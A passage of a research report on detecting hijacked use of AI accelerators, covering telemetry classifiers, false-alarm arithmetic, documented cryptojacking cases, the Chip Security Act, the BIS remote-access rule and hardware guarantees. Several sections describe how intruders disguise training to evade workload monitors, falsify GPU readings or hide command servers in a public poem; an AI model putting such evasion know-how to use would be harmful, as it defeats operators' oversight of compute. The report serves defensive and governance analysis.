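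A classifier is a program that learns such differences from labelled recordings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes one that uses nine readings Nvidia's management library already supplies, including utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature and data traffic. The software samples these once a second, splits the recording into 30-second windows and computes 166 numbers from each. Some are averages, while others measure how quickly memory use levels off or how closely the power readings resemble those from a few seconds earlier. Four hundred decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on those numbers, then vote on whether the window shows training.

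A single threshold on the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic would not be enough to tell inference from training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 inference-type set-ups on an H100 and found that 101 had the same ratio as training. Changes over time separate the two kinds of work.

### Accuracy, with and without an opponent

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of AI training, inference and other programs on nine GPU models, including 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier correctly judged whether a window showed training 98.2 per cent of the time, and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of other work as training. Earlier research, such as the MIT Supercloud workload classification challenge of 2022, had separated AI jobs from other computing when nobody was disguising the jobs. Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their classifier. Over five rounds they devised 20 families of disguise,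 such as imitating mining or mixing training with inference, and retrained the classifier after each round.

They then tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. It recognised at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised training that ran on several GPUs. It did worst against an attacker who knew its inner workings and hid small updates to part of a model among a large amount of inference, recognising that disguise only 42.6 per cent of the time. None of the tests used more than eight GPUs, and all depended on nobody falsifying the readings.

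Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that dependence by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy from five-second recordings, on models new to the classifier. The non-AI examples were an idle GPU and test programs such as sorting and copying memory. The examples didn't include mining, so the result doesn't show how well the method would identify it.

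Kimpson and colleagues simulated metering at the power supply of a data centre whose operator claims to be running inference while secretly running a large training job. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute window, with a meter that takes only two readings a second. None of the data came from a real data centre, and they haven't checked the inference half of their model against measured power.

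The evidence on mining is thinner. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, 2026) describes a test of an imitation miner on an Nvidia L40S. The miner drew 87 watts, compared with 349 for training and 45 at idle, with the clock near its maximum and reported utilisation at zero. That combination would be easy to spot, but the imitation used the same matrix multiplication as the training test, so real miners may look quite different.

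*Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) reviews an earlier detector that reached 99.86 per cent using fan speed, temperature, power, memory and utilisation. The paper notes that a GPU's temperature also depends on the room, the chip model and the thermal paste, so a detector tuned in one building may need retuning in another.

Network traffic can also reveal cryptocurrency mining. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CryptoCatch*, recognised mining from the timing and size of encrypted messages, without reading their contents. Their system then contacts the suspected server as mining software would and checks whether it answers like a pool. The second step cut false positives from around 30 per cent, which they give as the industry average, to below 5 per cent. An intruder who trains a model has no pool to contact, so this test applies only to miners.

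High scores in this field deserve some suspicion. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, found no public dataset of cloud mining attacks, so they used two general intrusion datasets instead. On one, common classifiers scored above 99.5 per cent when the test data resembled the training data, but only 77 to 80 per cent when the test included new types of attack. On the other dataset, a near-perfect score came mostly from the timestamps, because the attacks occurred in consecutive blocks of time.

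### When the intruder does the cluster's usual work

A classifier identifies the kind of work being run, which helps an operator only if the intruder's work is of a kind that shouldn't be there. The table gives the likely outcome when the classifier makes no mistakes.

| Approved work on the cluster | Intruder mines | Intruder trains or fine-tunes | Intruder runs a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
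| Training and fine-tuning | Stands out | Blends in | May stand out |
| Inference only | Stands out | Stands out | Blends in |
| Anything customers choose | Stands out if the provider bans mining | Blends in | Blends in |

The Malaysian provider in the example rents chips to the public, so it belongs in the last row. Suppose the intruder uses the 200 chips to fine-tune a language model, and a third of the provider's customers do the same. The intruder's readings then have the same distribution as those of honest fine-tuning jobs, so the total variation distance between them is zero. The classifier would correctly label all of these jobs as fine-tuning, and flagging every job with that label would catch the intruder along with a third of the customers.

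Even different programs can load a chip in similar ways. *Minos* (2026) groups data-centre programs by their power and performance, and uses the similarities to predict how a new program will behave, with an average error of 4 per cent for power. This suggests that a power profile is a poor way to identify a particular program. Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart, since Ansari expects their signatures to converge as their designs do.

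Classification is more useful when the operator knows what each job is supposed to be. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) identified 43 AI applications with mining code on two public hosting sites. One offered to enlarge images, and its settings specified A100s. Someone who started it had authorised image processing but also got a miner. Some of the applications had renamed their miners "jupyter" or "python", after ordinary tools in AI work, so program names were little help in spotting them. A classifier that recognised mining would have shown that the job didn't match what the user had authorised.

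Scher and Thiergart suggest a stricter comparison for international inspections. Inspectors would get temporary access to a program's code, so they would know exactly what was running while they measured the chip. They could then check whether later activity was close enough to the approved measurement. A cloud provider could similarly compare a customer's jobs with that customer's past jobs, though a customer's new project would also look unfamiliar. Verifiers could get stronger evidence by re-running samples of the declared work.

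### The Braiins case

In November 2026, attackers stole the proceeds of Bitcoin mining machines that kept working normally. Coin Insider's *Bitcoin Hashrate Hijacking Attack Hits More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* reports the findings of Braiins, which runs a mining pool. Many machines connect to their pool through Stratum V1, an old protocol that gives them no reliable way to check that the server is genuine. The attackers redirected internet traffic so that the machines connected to a false pool, then claimed the credit for the machines' work.

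Braiins recorded 19 incidents between 7 and 12 November, mainly in Brazil and Argentina. Four more followed on 20 November, each affecting between 1,050 and 1,600 sites, mostly in Europe. None of the 23 lasted longer than three hours. In one case, three machines in Brazil ran at full capacity while the legitimate pool recorded no work from them. Temperature and electricity use can stay normal throughout such an attack, so Braiins advises owners to compare the computing power their machines report with the figure on the pool's dashboard.

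This case shows that a theft can leave true hardware readings unchanged. A perfect classifier would have labelled the work as Bitcoin mining, which is what the owners wanted, and the theft was visible only in a record of who had received the results. The theft was not hijacked use in the strict sense, because the owners had chosen the program and the attackers didn't need to log in to the machines.

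An intruder who uses a stolen key to query a provider's language model does something similar. The chips run the approved model as usual, but the answers go to the wrong person. Comparing records is harder here than in Bitcoin mining, because a mining pool counts the work it receives, while few AI customers keep records that they could check against the provider's. Good records also help only if someone checks them. Sophos describes a miner in an earlier series of attacks who lost income over several weeks and did not notice at first, although the pool's payouts showed the gaps.

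### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose that a large platform runs 10,000 jobs a day and that one of them is hijacked. A detector catches 95 per cent of hijacked jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms a day, because 1 per cent of 9,999 is 99.99, and the share of its alarms that are real is

(1 × 0.95) / (1 × 0.95 + 9,999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0094

or slightly under 1 per cent. If each alarm takes an engineer 15 minutes to investigate, the platform needs 25 hours of work a day to find one hijack, and on one day in twenty the detector misses it anyway. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

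| Honest jobs wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 49% |

An alarm is as likely to be real as false only when the false-alarm rate is close to 0.01 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari measured a rate of 3.06 per cent, some 300 times higher. Their figure is for 30-second windows and a different question, whether a chip is training, so it gives only a rough idea of the gap. They note that an operator can set a stricter threshold without retraining the classifier. This reduces false alarms, but the classifier then misses more of the jobs it should catch.

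Chakravorty and Elsayed found a milder form of this problem. In one of their tests, 2.8 per cent of events were attacks, 280 times the share in the calculation above. Most of their classifiers caught 97 per cent of the attacks, but about 57 per cent of the events they flagged were harmless. One classifier raised almost no false alarms but missed more than a quarter of the attacks.

The National Research Platform, a shared network for American researchers with more than 1,400 GPUs, has had trouble with cryptocurrency miners who got in through poorly secured services that its users ran. According to *The National Research Platform* (Weitzel, Graves and colleagues, 2025), staff first relied on alerts for overloaded machines, but legitimate use often triggered them. They switched to Falco, an open-source tool that records the commands and software behind each process and can apply specific rules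 for mining.

The example cluster is much smaller. If it ran 200 jobs a day, or 1,400 in the hijacked week, the same detector would raise only about 14 false alarms that week. Roughly one alarm in sixteen would be real, and an engineer could check them all in an afternoon. But no detector can achieve those detection and false-alarm rates unless the total variation distance between honest and hijacked readings is at least 0.94. Mining might differ that much from the honest jobs on a training cluster, but fine-tuning on a cluster where other people are also fine-tuning wouldn't come close.

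A second test can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two such tests with the rates above would together flag one honest job in 10,000 and still catch about 90 per cent of hijacks. Shi and colleagues' second test, contacting the suspected pool, helps because it does not rely on the traffic pattern that raised the suspicion. *CryptoGuard* (2025) also works in two stages, first picking out suspicious machines in a cloud and then looking for the miner among the programs on them. Two classifiers that use the same power trace would help less, since both could misclassify an odd but honest job.

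Time can do some of the work of a second test. Kimpson and colleagues compare each five-minute window with 5,000 windows of simulated honest use. They calculate p, roughly the share of honest windows that look at least as much like training, and convert it into a score:

e = 1 / (2√p)

A window with a p of 0.25 scores 1, and one with a p of 0.01 scores 5. The method multiplies the scores together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. In honest use the average score is 1, and if the windows are independent, the probability that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the monitoring lasts. Five windows in a row with a p of 0.01 are enough for an alarm, since 5⁵ is 3,125. The method could therefore detect suspicious work within half an hour. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest use.

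Repeated checks remove random errors but not errors caused by the nature of the job. Kimpson and colleagues list several innocent workloads that could have a cycle like that of training, such as inference on large batches at regular intervals. A customer who ran one every night could trigger a false alarm every night. The operator could keep a list of such workloads, but an intruder who saw the list could imitate them.

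### Slow and disguised intruders

The intruder in the example could take 4 chips instead of 200 and use the same 33,600 GPU-hours over 50 weeks. The cluster's average load would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. With the weekly variation of 10 points assumed earlier, the total variation distance for one week is about 0.016. Combining all 50 weeks raises it only to 0.11, even if each week varies independently, so no rule based on total load could do much better than guessing.

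Readings for each chip are far more revealing if the intruder works outside the scheduler. Four unreserved chips that are busy for 168 hours a week would stand out among idle chips that average less than two hours of legitimate use each. Rotating the work among all 410 idle chips would add 1.6 hours to each, and a careful operator might still notice that their use had roughly doubled. The slow intruder is safest inside a large customer's account, because four extra chips add only 2 per cent to the bill of a customer who rents 200.

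A power meter on the building is poorly suited to catching such a small theft. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the honest data centre has four small training runs in the background, each using 1.25 per cent of the AI workload's peak power. On the example cluster, each run would use about 13 chips, so a four-chip intruder would be smaller than the runs that the method has to ignore. But four chips can't train a large model quickly, and in 50 weeks the customer may change the stolen password.

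Disguising training as inference wastes computing, but this deters an intruder less than an owner because the operator pays for the stolen computing. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of making training look like inference, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. In a small-scale test by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. Losses of this size might discourage a company that pays for its own chips. An intruder who lost 69 per cent of the speed would still get more than 10,000 GPU-hours of useful training from the 33,600 stolen.

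A disguise can also leave traces. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power draw at the wall socket and compared it with the GPU's reported power. The gap was usually 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts for four of their disguises, which kept the main processor busy. Server power meters could therefore help to expose an intruder who uses such a disguise. An intruder whose work already resembles the customers' work doesn't need a disguise and leaves no such trace.

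### What lawful customers give up

Honest customers may object to having their work classified. The provider would learn when they train models and when they serve users, which a competitor or a government might also want to know. Better sensors increase this privacy risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from a chip revealed a model's structure and parameters, and other work that reconstructed users' text from the pattern of activity inside certain models.

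Rahman and Tajdari reply that their nine readings give no access to a model's parameters, its training data or the user's code. The provider also already has some of the information. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a provider can roughly classify a customer's workload from billing data alone, because a customer who rents many chips with fast connections between them is probably training a large model. These are fair points about content, but they don't fully address the concern of a customer who wants to keep the timing of its projects private.

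Collecting less data is a better way to protect customers' secrets. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate 256-fold, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent, so a monitor could record far less than the probe can capture. Nobody has shown that the reduced recordings are free of secrets, though. The building meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose measures all customers together, so it reveals little about any one of them, but an operator couldn't use it to find the hijacked job either.

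False alarms also intrude on customers' privacy. At 100 a day, the platform's staff would inspect 100 honest customers' jobs for every hijack they found. Some customers might still want the monitoring, since a thief with a stolen key spends their money. A provider could make monitoring optional and send each alert to the customer before anyone opens the job, because the customer can often say at once whether the job is theirs.

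## How hijacks have been discovered, and who must be told

A customer can disown a job only after somebody notices it. In most publicly documented hijacks of AI systems, a security researcher or a cloud company's engineer, rather than the victim, noticed the hijack.

### Five documented cases

The table lists break-ins that affected AI hardware or AI services and that somebody has described in public.

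| Case | How the intruder got in | Who found it | Evidence reported | Role of a chip-level mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay 2.0, found November 2025 | Ray clusters open to the internet | Oligo, a security company | Attackers' scripts and the clusters' job histories | None reported, though GPU memory readings supported the evidence on one cluster |
| Amazon credential campaign, found November 2025 | Stolen credentials for customers' accounts | Engineers on Amazon's GuardDuty service | The same techniques in several accounts | None reported |
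| National Research Platform, described in 2025 | Poorly secured services that users ran | The platform's own staff | Overload alerts, then records of commands and programs | None reported |
| PoeLLM, active since April 2026 | Known flaws in exposed AI services and developer tools | Black Lotus Labs | Traffic to the attackers' control server | None reported |
| REF3364, October 2026 | An exposed Ray job agent | Elastic Security Labs | Malicious jobs and files on the server | None reported, and the intruders had falsified the GPU readings |

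The Amazon attackers logged in to customers' accounts with stolen credentials that carried broad permissions, and exploited no flaw in Amazon's own systems, according to TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials*. They checked how much computing each account could rent and had most of their miners running within minutes. Some of the machine groups they set up used high-performance GPUs. They also created new users and switched on a setting that blocks the usual way of shutting a machine down remotely.

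The attackers had management-level control of each customer's account, though not of Amazon itself. A location check would have shown that the chips were in the right buildings, and attestation would have shown that they were genuine. Engineers at GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, exposed the campaign because they could compare accounts. A customer looking at one account would have seen only an odd burst of rentals.

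Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecoms company Lumen, also benefited from seeing many victims at once. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* reports that the team found PoeLLM while studying a flaw in another product, the company gateway Ivanti Sentry. In early June 2026, a compromised gateway contacted an unfamiliar server and then began scanning the internet for other vulnerable machines. The team followed traffic to that server and traced a campaign that had infected more than 3,400 servers, mostly in the United States and Western Europe.

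Infected machines located their control server through a poem in a public code repository. The malware took four words from fixed places in the poem and turned each into a number, and together the numbers formed the server's internet address. The attackers edited the poem 11 times, each time directing the machines to a new server, so blocking a single address would have worked only until the next edit.

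Most victims appeared to be running vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM, which passes requests to language models, or Ollama, which runs models on the owner's machine. The malware mined cryptocurrency and searched for new victims. The 3,400 figure is a count of servers, not GPUs, and some of those servers may have had no accelerator. It is good evidence that intruders look for AI services, but not an estimate of stolen accelerator time.

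### What the cases leave out

These cases are a sample of the hijacks that somebody noticed and chose to publish, so they leave out any that went unnoticed or that a provider found and kept quiet.

Wide campaigns are more likely to enter the sample than narrow ones. If each of N victims has an independent chance p of noticing, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p, the chance that someone notices an intruder on any one server, is only 0.1 per cent. A campaign against 3,400 servers would still have about a 97 per cent chance of being noticed by somebody. The hijack of the Malaysian provider in the example, however, has a single victim. An intruder who wanted 200 good accelerators for a week, and did not try to spread, would leave far less evidence for a company like Lumen or Amazon to compare.

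Mining is probably over-represented too. All five cases involved it, but mining is easier to notice because security companies know the software well and it usually has to contact a pool. Suppose that intruders used stolen chips for mining and for running AI models equally often, and that defenders noticed 30 per cent of the mining and 3 per cent of the model use. Ten out of every eleven known cases would then be mining. We therefore can't tell from the published record how often intruders do AI work on stolen chips.

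The five cases are also weak evidence against chip-level mechanisms. Even in a fair sample, a method that caught 45 per cent of hijacks would have caught none of the five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Most of the mechanisms also weren't in place. On-chip licences of the kind Petrie designed are still proposals, and no GPU signs its usage readings. The better reason to doubt location checks and firmware attestation is that a hijack doesn't change what they measure.

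The cases do show that hijacks of AI systems happen and can last. PoeLLM's operators had published the first version of their poem on 13 April, about seven weeks before the gateway exposed them, and ShadowRay 2.0 may have run for more than a year. Defenders found the intruders by examining network traffic, account activity and programs on the server, which doesn't require a new kind of chip.

### Who has reason to look

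The operator owns the machines and pays for their electricity, but its direct losses from a hijack can be small, which weakens its reason to look for one. In the example, the provider loses little more than the electricity, which costs less than $1,700. If the intruder uses a customer's key, the provider even records $100,000 to $135,000 in extra sales until the customer disputes the invoice. The customer then has the stronger reason to look, but can see only its own account.

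Monitoring pays for itself when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance of a hijack in a given year, q is the share of the loss that monitoring would prevent, L is the loss and c is the yearly cost of monitoring. Suppose p is 20 per cent, q is 80 per cent, and an engineer who costs $60 an hour spends an hour a week on the task. Monitoring then costs $3,120 a year and is worthwhile only if a hijack would cost the operator more than $19,500. The electricity alone comes nowhere near that, whereas the full market price of the stolen time is well above it. A provider with customers waiting for machines would monitor, while one with many idle machines might not bother.

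Most real intruders put more than computing time at risk. The Black Lotus researchers consider data loss and movement into a victim's other systems more serious than mining. An operator who considers these dangers has good reason to look for intruders, but still leaves out harm to other people, such as a cyberattack prepared on the hijacked chips, because the operator doesn't suffer it.

Security companies look for hijacks because their findings help them win customers. They mostly see systems exposed to the internet and traffic on networks they monitor. Nvidia will see many providers' activity through Fleet Intelligence, but it is looking for smuggled chips and has no list of authorised jobs.

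An export-control regulator may care a great deal about who used the chips, but it has the least information. It learns from licence applications and reports where chips are meant to be and who is meant to hold them, and the hijack changes neither. Malaysia's government may soon know slightly more. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) mentions a statement by the country's trade minister that data centres there will have to disclose GPU imports and power use. If the example provider reported its electricity use monthly, the accelerators' total would rise from about 294,000 to 311,000 kilowatt-hours in the month of the hijack. That 5.7 per cent increase is slightly less than one standard deviation under the variation assumed earlier, so an official would have no reason to ask about it.

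### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a companion bill. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Options include periodic on-site audits and location checks that use timed messages. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill accepts just one of these options and that "periodic" audits needn't be random, so a dishonest holder could prepare for them.

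Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a longer version on 28 June for inclusion in a larger House bill. It sets out this sequence:

1. Commerce studies the possible mechanisms and reports to Congress within 210 days of the law's enactment.
2. It proposes regulations within 270 days and issues a final rule within a year.
3. Two years after enactment, and then annually for three more years, it assesses whether the mechanisms need improving.
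4. It may make an improved mechanism compulsory within two years of completing an assessment.

Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current end user of each exported chip. Alternatively, the text allows a trusted company, normally an American one, to state periodically that all its chips are accounted for. In a hijack, the operator could make that statement truthfully, because every chip would still be in its rack.

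The amendment limits what Commerce may demand. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a restriction on where a chip works) or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The rules would not apply to chips in the United States. The first set of mechanisms must use techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, which appears to rule out signed usage readings for now because nobody has built the firmware for them.

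### Whether a hijack in place would count

Earlier drafts came closer to covering hijacked use. *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, would have had Commerce look for further mechanisms to "prevent, hinder, and detect the unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. A marked-up draft of 15 July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), appears to replace the last part of that phrase with "diversion", which narrows the aim from misuse in general to the diversion of chips.

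The June 2026 amendment partly restores the older idea, but only as a subject for study. Commerce would first have to identify mechanisms that could verify whether a chip had been "illegally diverted or accessed". It would then have to require mechanisms, but these would need to verify only whether a chip had been illegally diverted to "destinations of concern", which the text defines as countries. Later assessments would also have to examine ways to prevent unauthorised use. If the law took effect at the end of 2026, a compulsory mechanism based on the first of those later assessments might not arrive until 2030.

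The duty to report also changed. A version dated 29 August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required anyone licensed to export, re-export or transfer the chips to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a user other than the one named in the licence, or had been tampered with. Under the June 2026 text, Commerce "may" require reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, including cases with evidence of tampering. The text allows time to repair a faulty mechanism.

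The difference can be seen by applying both versions to the example cluster.

| Event | August 2025 version | June 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves move 200 chips to Hainan | Reportable | Reportable, if Commerce creates the duty |
| An intruder runs jobs with a stolen key | Arguable | Not reportable |
| An intruder disables the location software | Reportable as tampering | Probably reportable, if Commerce creates the duty |
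| An intruder falsifies GPU usage readings | Only if those readings belong to a chip security mechanism | The same, if Commerce creates the duty |

The August 2025 version arguably covers the stolen key, because the intruder is certainly a user whom the licence doesn't name. But export lawyers normally use "diverted" for goods that go to the wrong recipient, and here the operator still holds the chips. Even on the wider reading, the duty would fall on the exporter, who would learn of the break-in only if the Malaysian provider told them. The June wording leaves little doubt that the case isn't covered, because a chip that stays in Malaysia hasn't gone to another country.

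Tampering is more likely to lead to a report. A duty written this way would produce reports of clumsy host-level intruders who disable the location software, but miss intruders who have only a stolen password.

### Status and dispute

The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By 11 November, the Senate's version of the defence bill included it and two other measures on chip sales to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

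Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved including the three measures in the defence bill. People who spoke anonymously about the private talks said that his was the last approval the negotiators needed and that the measures had changed little. In early December 2026 Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The June amendment is a reasonable guide to what the law may contain, but the final wording could differ on the points that matter for hijacking.

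The bill's supporters mainly cite smuggling. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says the bill is meant to keep advanced chips from unauthorised countries and end users. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argues that a country exporting such chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, goes further and presents location verification as a way of denying adversaries "access to computing power". It can do this only when the adversary needs to possess the chip, rather than just log in to it.

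The industry's main objection, Eastland reports, was that chip tracking was untested and possibly technically infeasible, as Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued. Rehman guesses that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, also lengthened the bill's deadlines. The feasibility argument is weaker now that timed messages have worked on H100s and Nvidia requires foreign AI cloud providers to run Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia had also privately told Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America.

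Security objections have held up better, because monitoring software can help an attacker, as the exposed DCGM Exporter pages showed. The June amendment requires Commerce to examine whether each new method would create vulnerabilities. It also lets Commerce waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

### The remote-access rule

The rule that the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 deals directly with remote use of chips, so it might seem to fit hijacking better than the Chip Security Act does. The announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule should stop certain companies from evading chip controls by using data centres in third countries. These companies have their headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

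The main duty falls on suppliers, who need a licence if they have "knowledge" that their chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with computing above the 12-million-unit threshold (about 750 H100s). Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must also warn recipients that a later change of use may need a licence. On Katten's reading in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use if the data centre won't supply information about its customers.

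Data-centre operators have to check who owns their customers, and may need a licence if a later change of use takes them over the threshold. Operators who were already over it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. Capacity in several data centres counts together if they are linked to share work, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

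If the intruder in the example works for a company in Shenzhen, the rule arguably applies, because the company would be using controlled chips in another company's data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "remote access". The term generally means using such chips, typically by renting them, but an intruder uses them without renting.

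The case against is stronger because the rule's wording poorly fits the victim of a break-in, and the Malaysian provider doesn't know of the theft. As WilmerHale points out, the bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export regulations. Its authority over remote access is therefore already open to argument, and extending that authority to victims of theft would be even harder to defend.

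The provider's position might change if it learned that a Shenzhen company was behind the jobs and let them continue, because a regulator could then argue that it was knowingly providing the computing power. Even then, the amount would probably be too small. All 410 of the cluster's idle chips, if they were H100s, would total about 6.5 million units, roughly half the threshold. The threshold applies to capacity, so a hijack of 200 chips that lasted a year would come no closer to it than one that lasted a week.

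An exception could arise if the provider already had Chinese customers. If it rented them 560 H100s, it would be at about 8.9 million units, and the intruder's 200 would bring the total to just over 12 million. It is unclear whether stolen capacity would count. If it did, a break-in could put a compliant provider over the limit without its knowledge.

An intruder also bypasses the customer checks, and the rule does not require anyone to report a break-in. Other laws may require the provider to report it, for example if the intruder took personal data, but that report would not normally go to an export-control office.

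The bureau could ask for such reports without a new law, because most Malaysian buyers now need a licence, and a licence can carry conditions, as the January 2026 rule on sales to China and Macau shows. A condition could require these buyers to report any unauthorised use of the licensed chips within a fixed number of days. The reports would be most useful if the bureau passed the technical details to other operators, who could then search for the same intruder, much as Amazon's engineers compared accounts.

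A requirement to report all discovered break-ins might discourage operators from looking for them, because operators may fear losing their licences. The bureau could reduce that fear by promising not to penalise operators who report promptly. It could also require a minimum level of monitoring, such as comparing busy chips with approved jobs every hour.

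## Guarantees about the work itself

Comparing chip activity with approved jobs exposes an intruder only if the activity readings are accurate and nobody has forged an approval. A workload-level guarantee, which would establish what ran, who approved it, and that nothing else ran, would ensure both. Researchers have proposed most of the necessary parts, usually so that rival governments could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't verify rules about data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

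Their judgement assumes a state that owns the chips and may want to cheat. An operator looking for an intruder has an easier task, because it only has to check whether the right person approved the exact program being run, not work out what the program does.

A full scheme would have seven parts.

| Part | What it establishes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed job approval | Who authorised the work | Operators could build it with existing security keys |
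| Measurement of code and model | What the server loaded | Early versions |
| Gatekeeper beside the chip | That only approved work ran | Early prototypes |
| Complete accounting | That no running time is missing | Possible where operators can trust the readings |
| Protected log | That nobody has rewritten the record | Operators could build it now |
| Alarm to a named party | That somebody learns of a mismatch | Mainly a matter of organisation |
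| Re-running of samples | That the record describes the real work | Research tests |

### Approving a job

A signed job approval is a short file that a named person signs before a job starts:

approval = Sign_a(H(code), H(model), customer, chips, start, end, serial)

Here, a is the approver's private key and H is a hash function. The hashes tie the approval to one program and one model, so an intruder can't attach it to a miner. The number of chips and the two times limit the job's size, and the serial number stops anyone from using the approval twice.

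The signing key should stay inside a smart card or USB security key, which signs files without releasing it. Unlike a password, the signing key can then be used only by someone who has the device or controls a computer connected to it. Malicious software on that computer could still show the approver one job and send another for signature. A device that displays the customer's name and the number of chips on its own screen would make this harder.

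Nobody can sign every job on a busy cloud by hand. A person could instead sign a standing permission that lets a customer use up to 20 chips until the end of the month, and software could approve jobs within that limit. Anything above it would need a new signature. An intruder who wanted 200 chips would have to break into at least ten such accounts or obtain an approver's device.

### Checking what the server loads

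The server has to check that the code and model it loads match the approval. Measurements taken at launch leave out scripts that arrive later, which is why a miner can run inside an approved copy of Ray. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a remedy that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing. Security keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the software that the server loads first. They also sign a temporary key, which then signs any code or data that arrives later. An auditor with the full logs could see that Ray had received an unapproved mining script.

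This record covers only work inside the protected environment. Petrie and Aarne point out that it doesn't stop anyone from running other software without the safeguards, so a host-level intruder could start a miner elsewhere on the server. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips issue a signed certificate for every job and keep a permanent count of them, so an auditor would notice a missing certificate. That would require every chip to run the certificate software continuously, with no way to switch it off.

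### A guarantee processor beside the chip

A Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, would add a second, simpler processor to watch the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) places this guarantee processor between the chip and everything else, with access to all the instructions and data that pass in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both. The guarantee processor could sign statements about the chip's work or block work that broke a rule. A rule to prevent hijacking would require every program sent to the GPU to belong to a job with a valid approval.

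In one version Petrie and Aarne describe, the software declares each operation as it goes to the chip, and the guarantee processor recomputes random portions to confirm the declarations. They estimate each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of declarations a second. The example cluster would produce about 10 megabytes a second, or 6.2 terabytes a week, which fits on one large disk. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, so the guarantee processors would have to divide the checking.

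The enclosure is one of the hardest parts to build, because it has to resist tampering by a skilled owner while letting up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. An operator worried only about remote intruders could do without it, as long as the server's operating system can't reprogram the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne consider replacing the network card, which already contains a programmable processor. But a miner that stays within one server sends very little through that card, so the card would also need to read the GPU's memory directly. GPUs can allow this, although Nvidia's current confidential computing blocks it.

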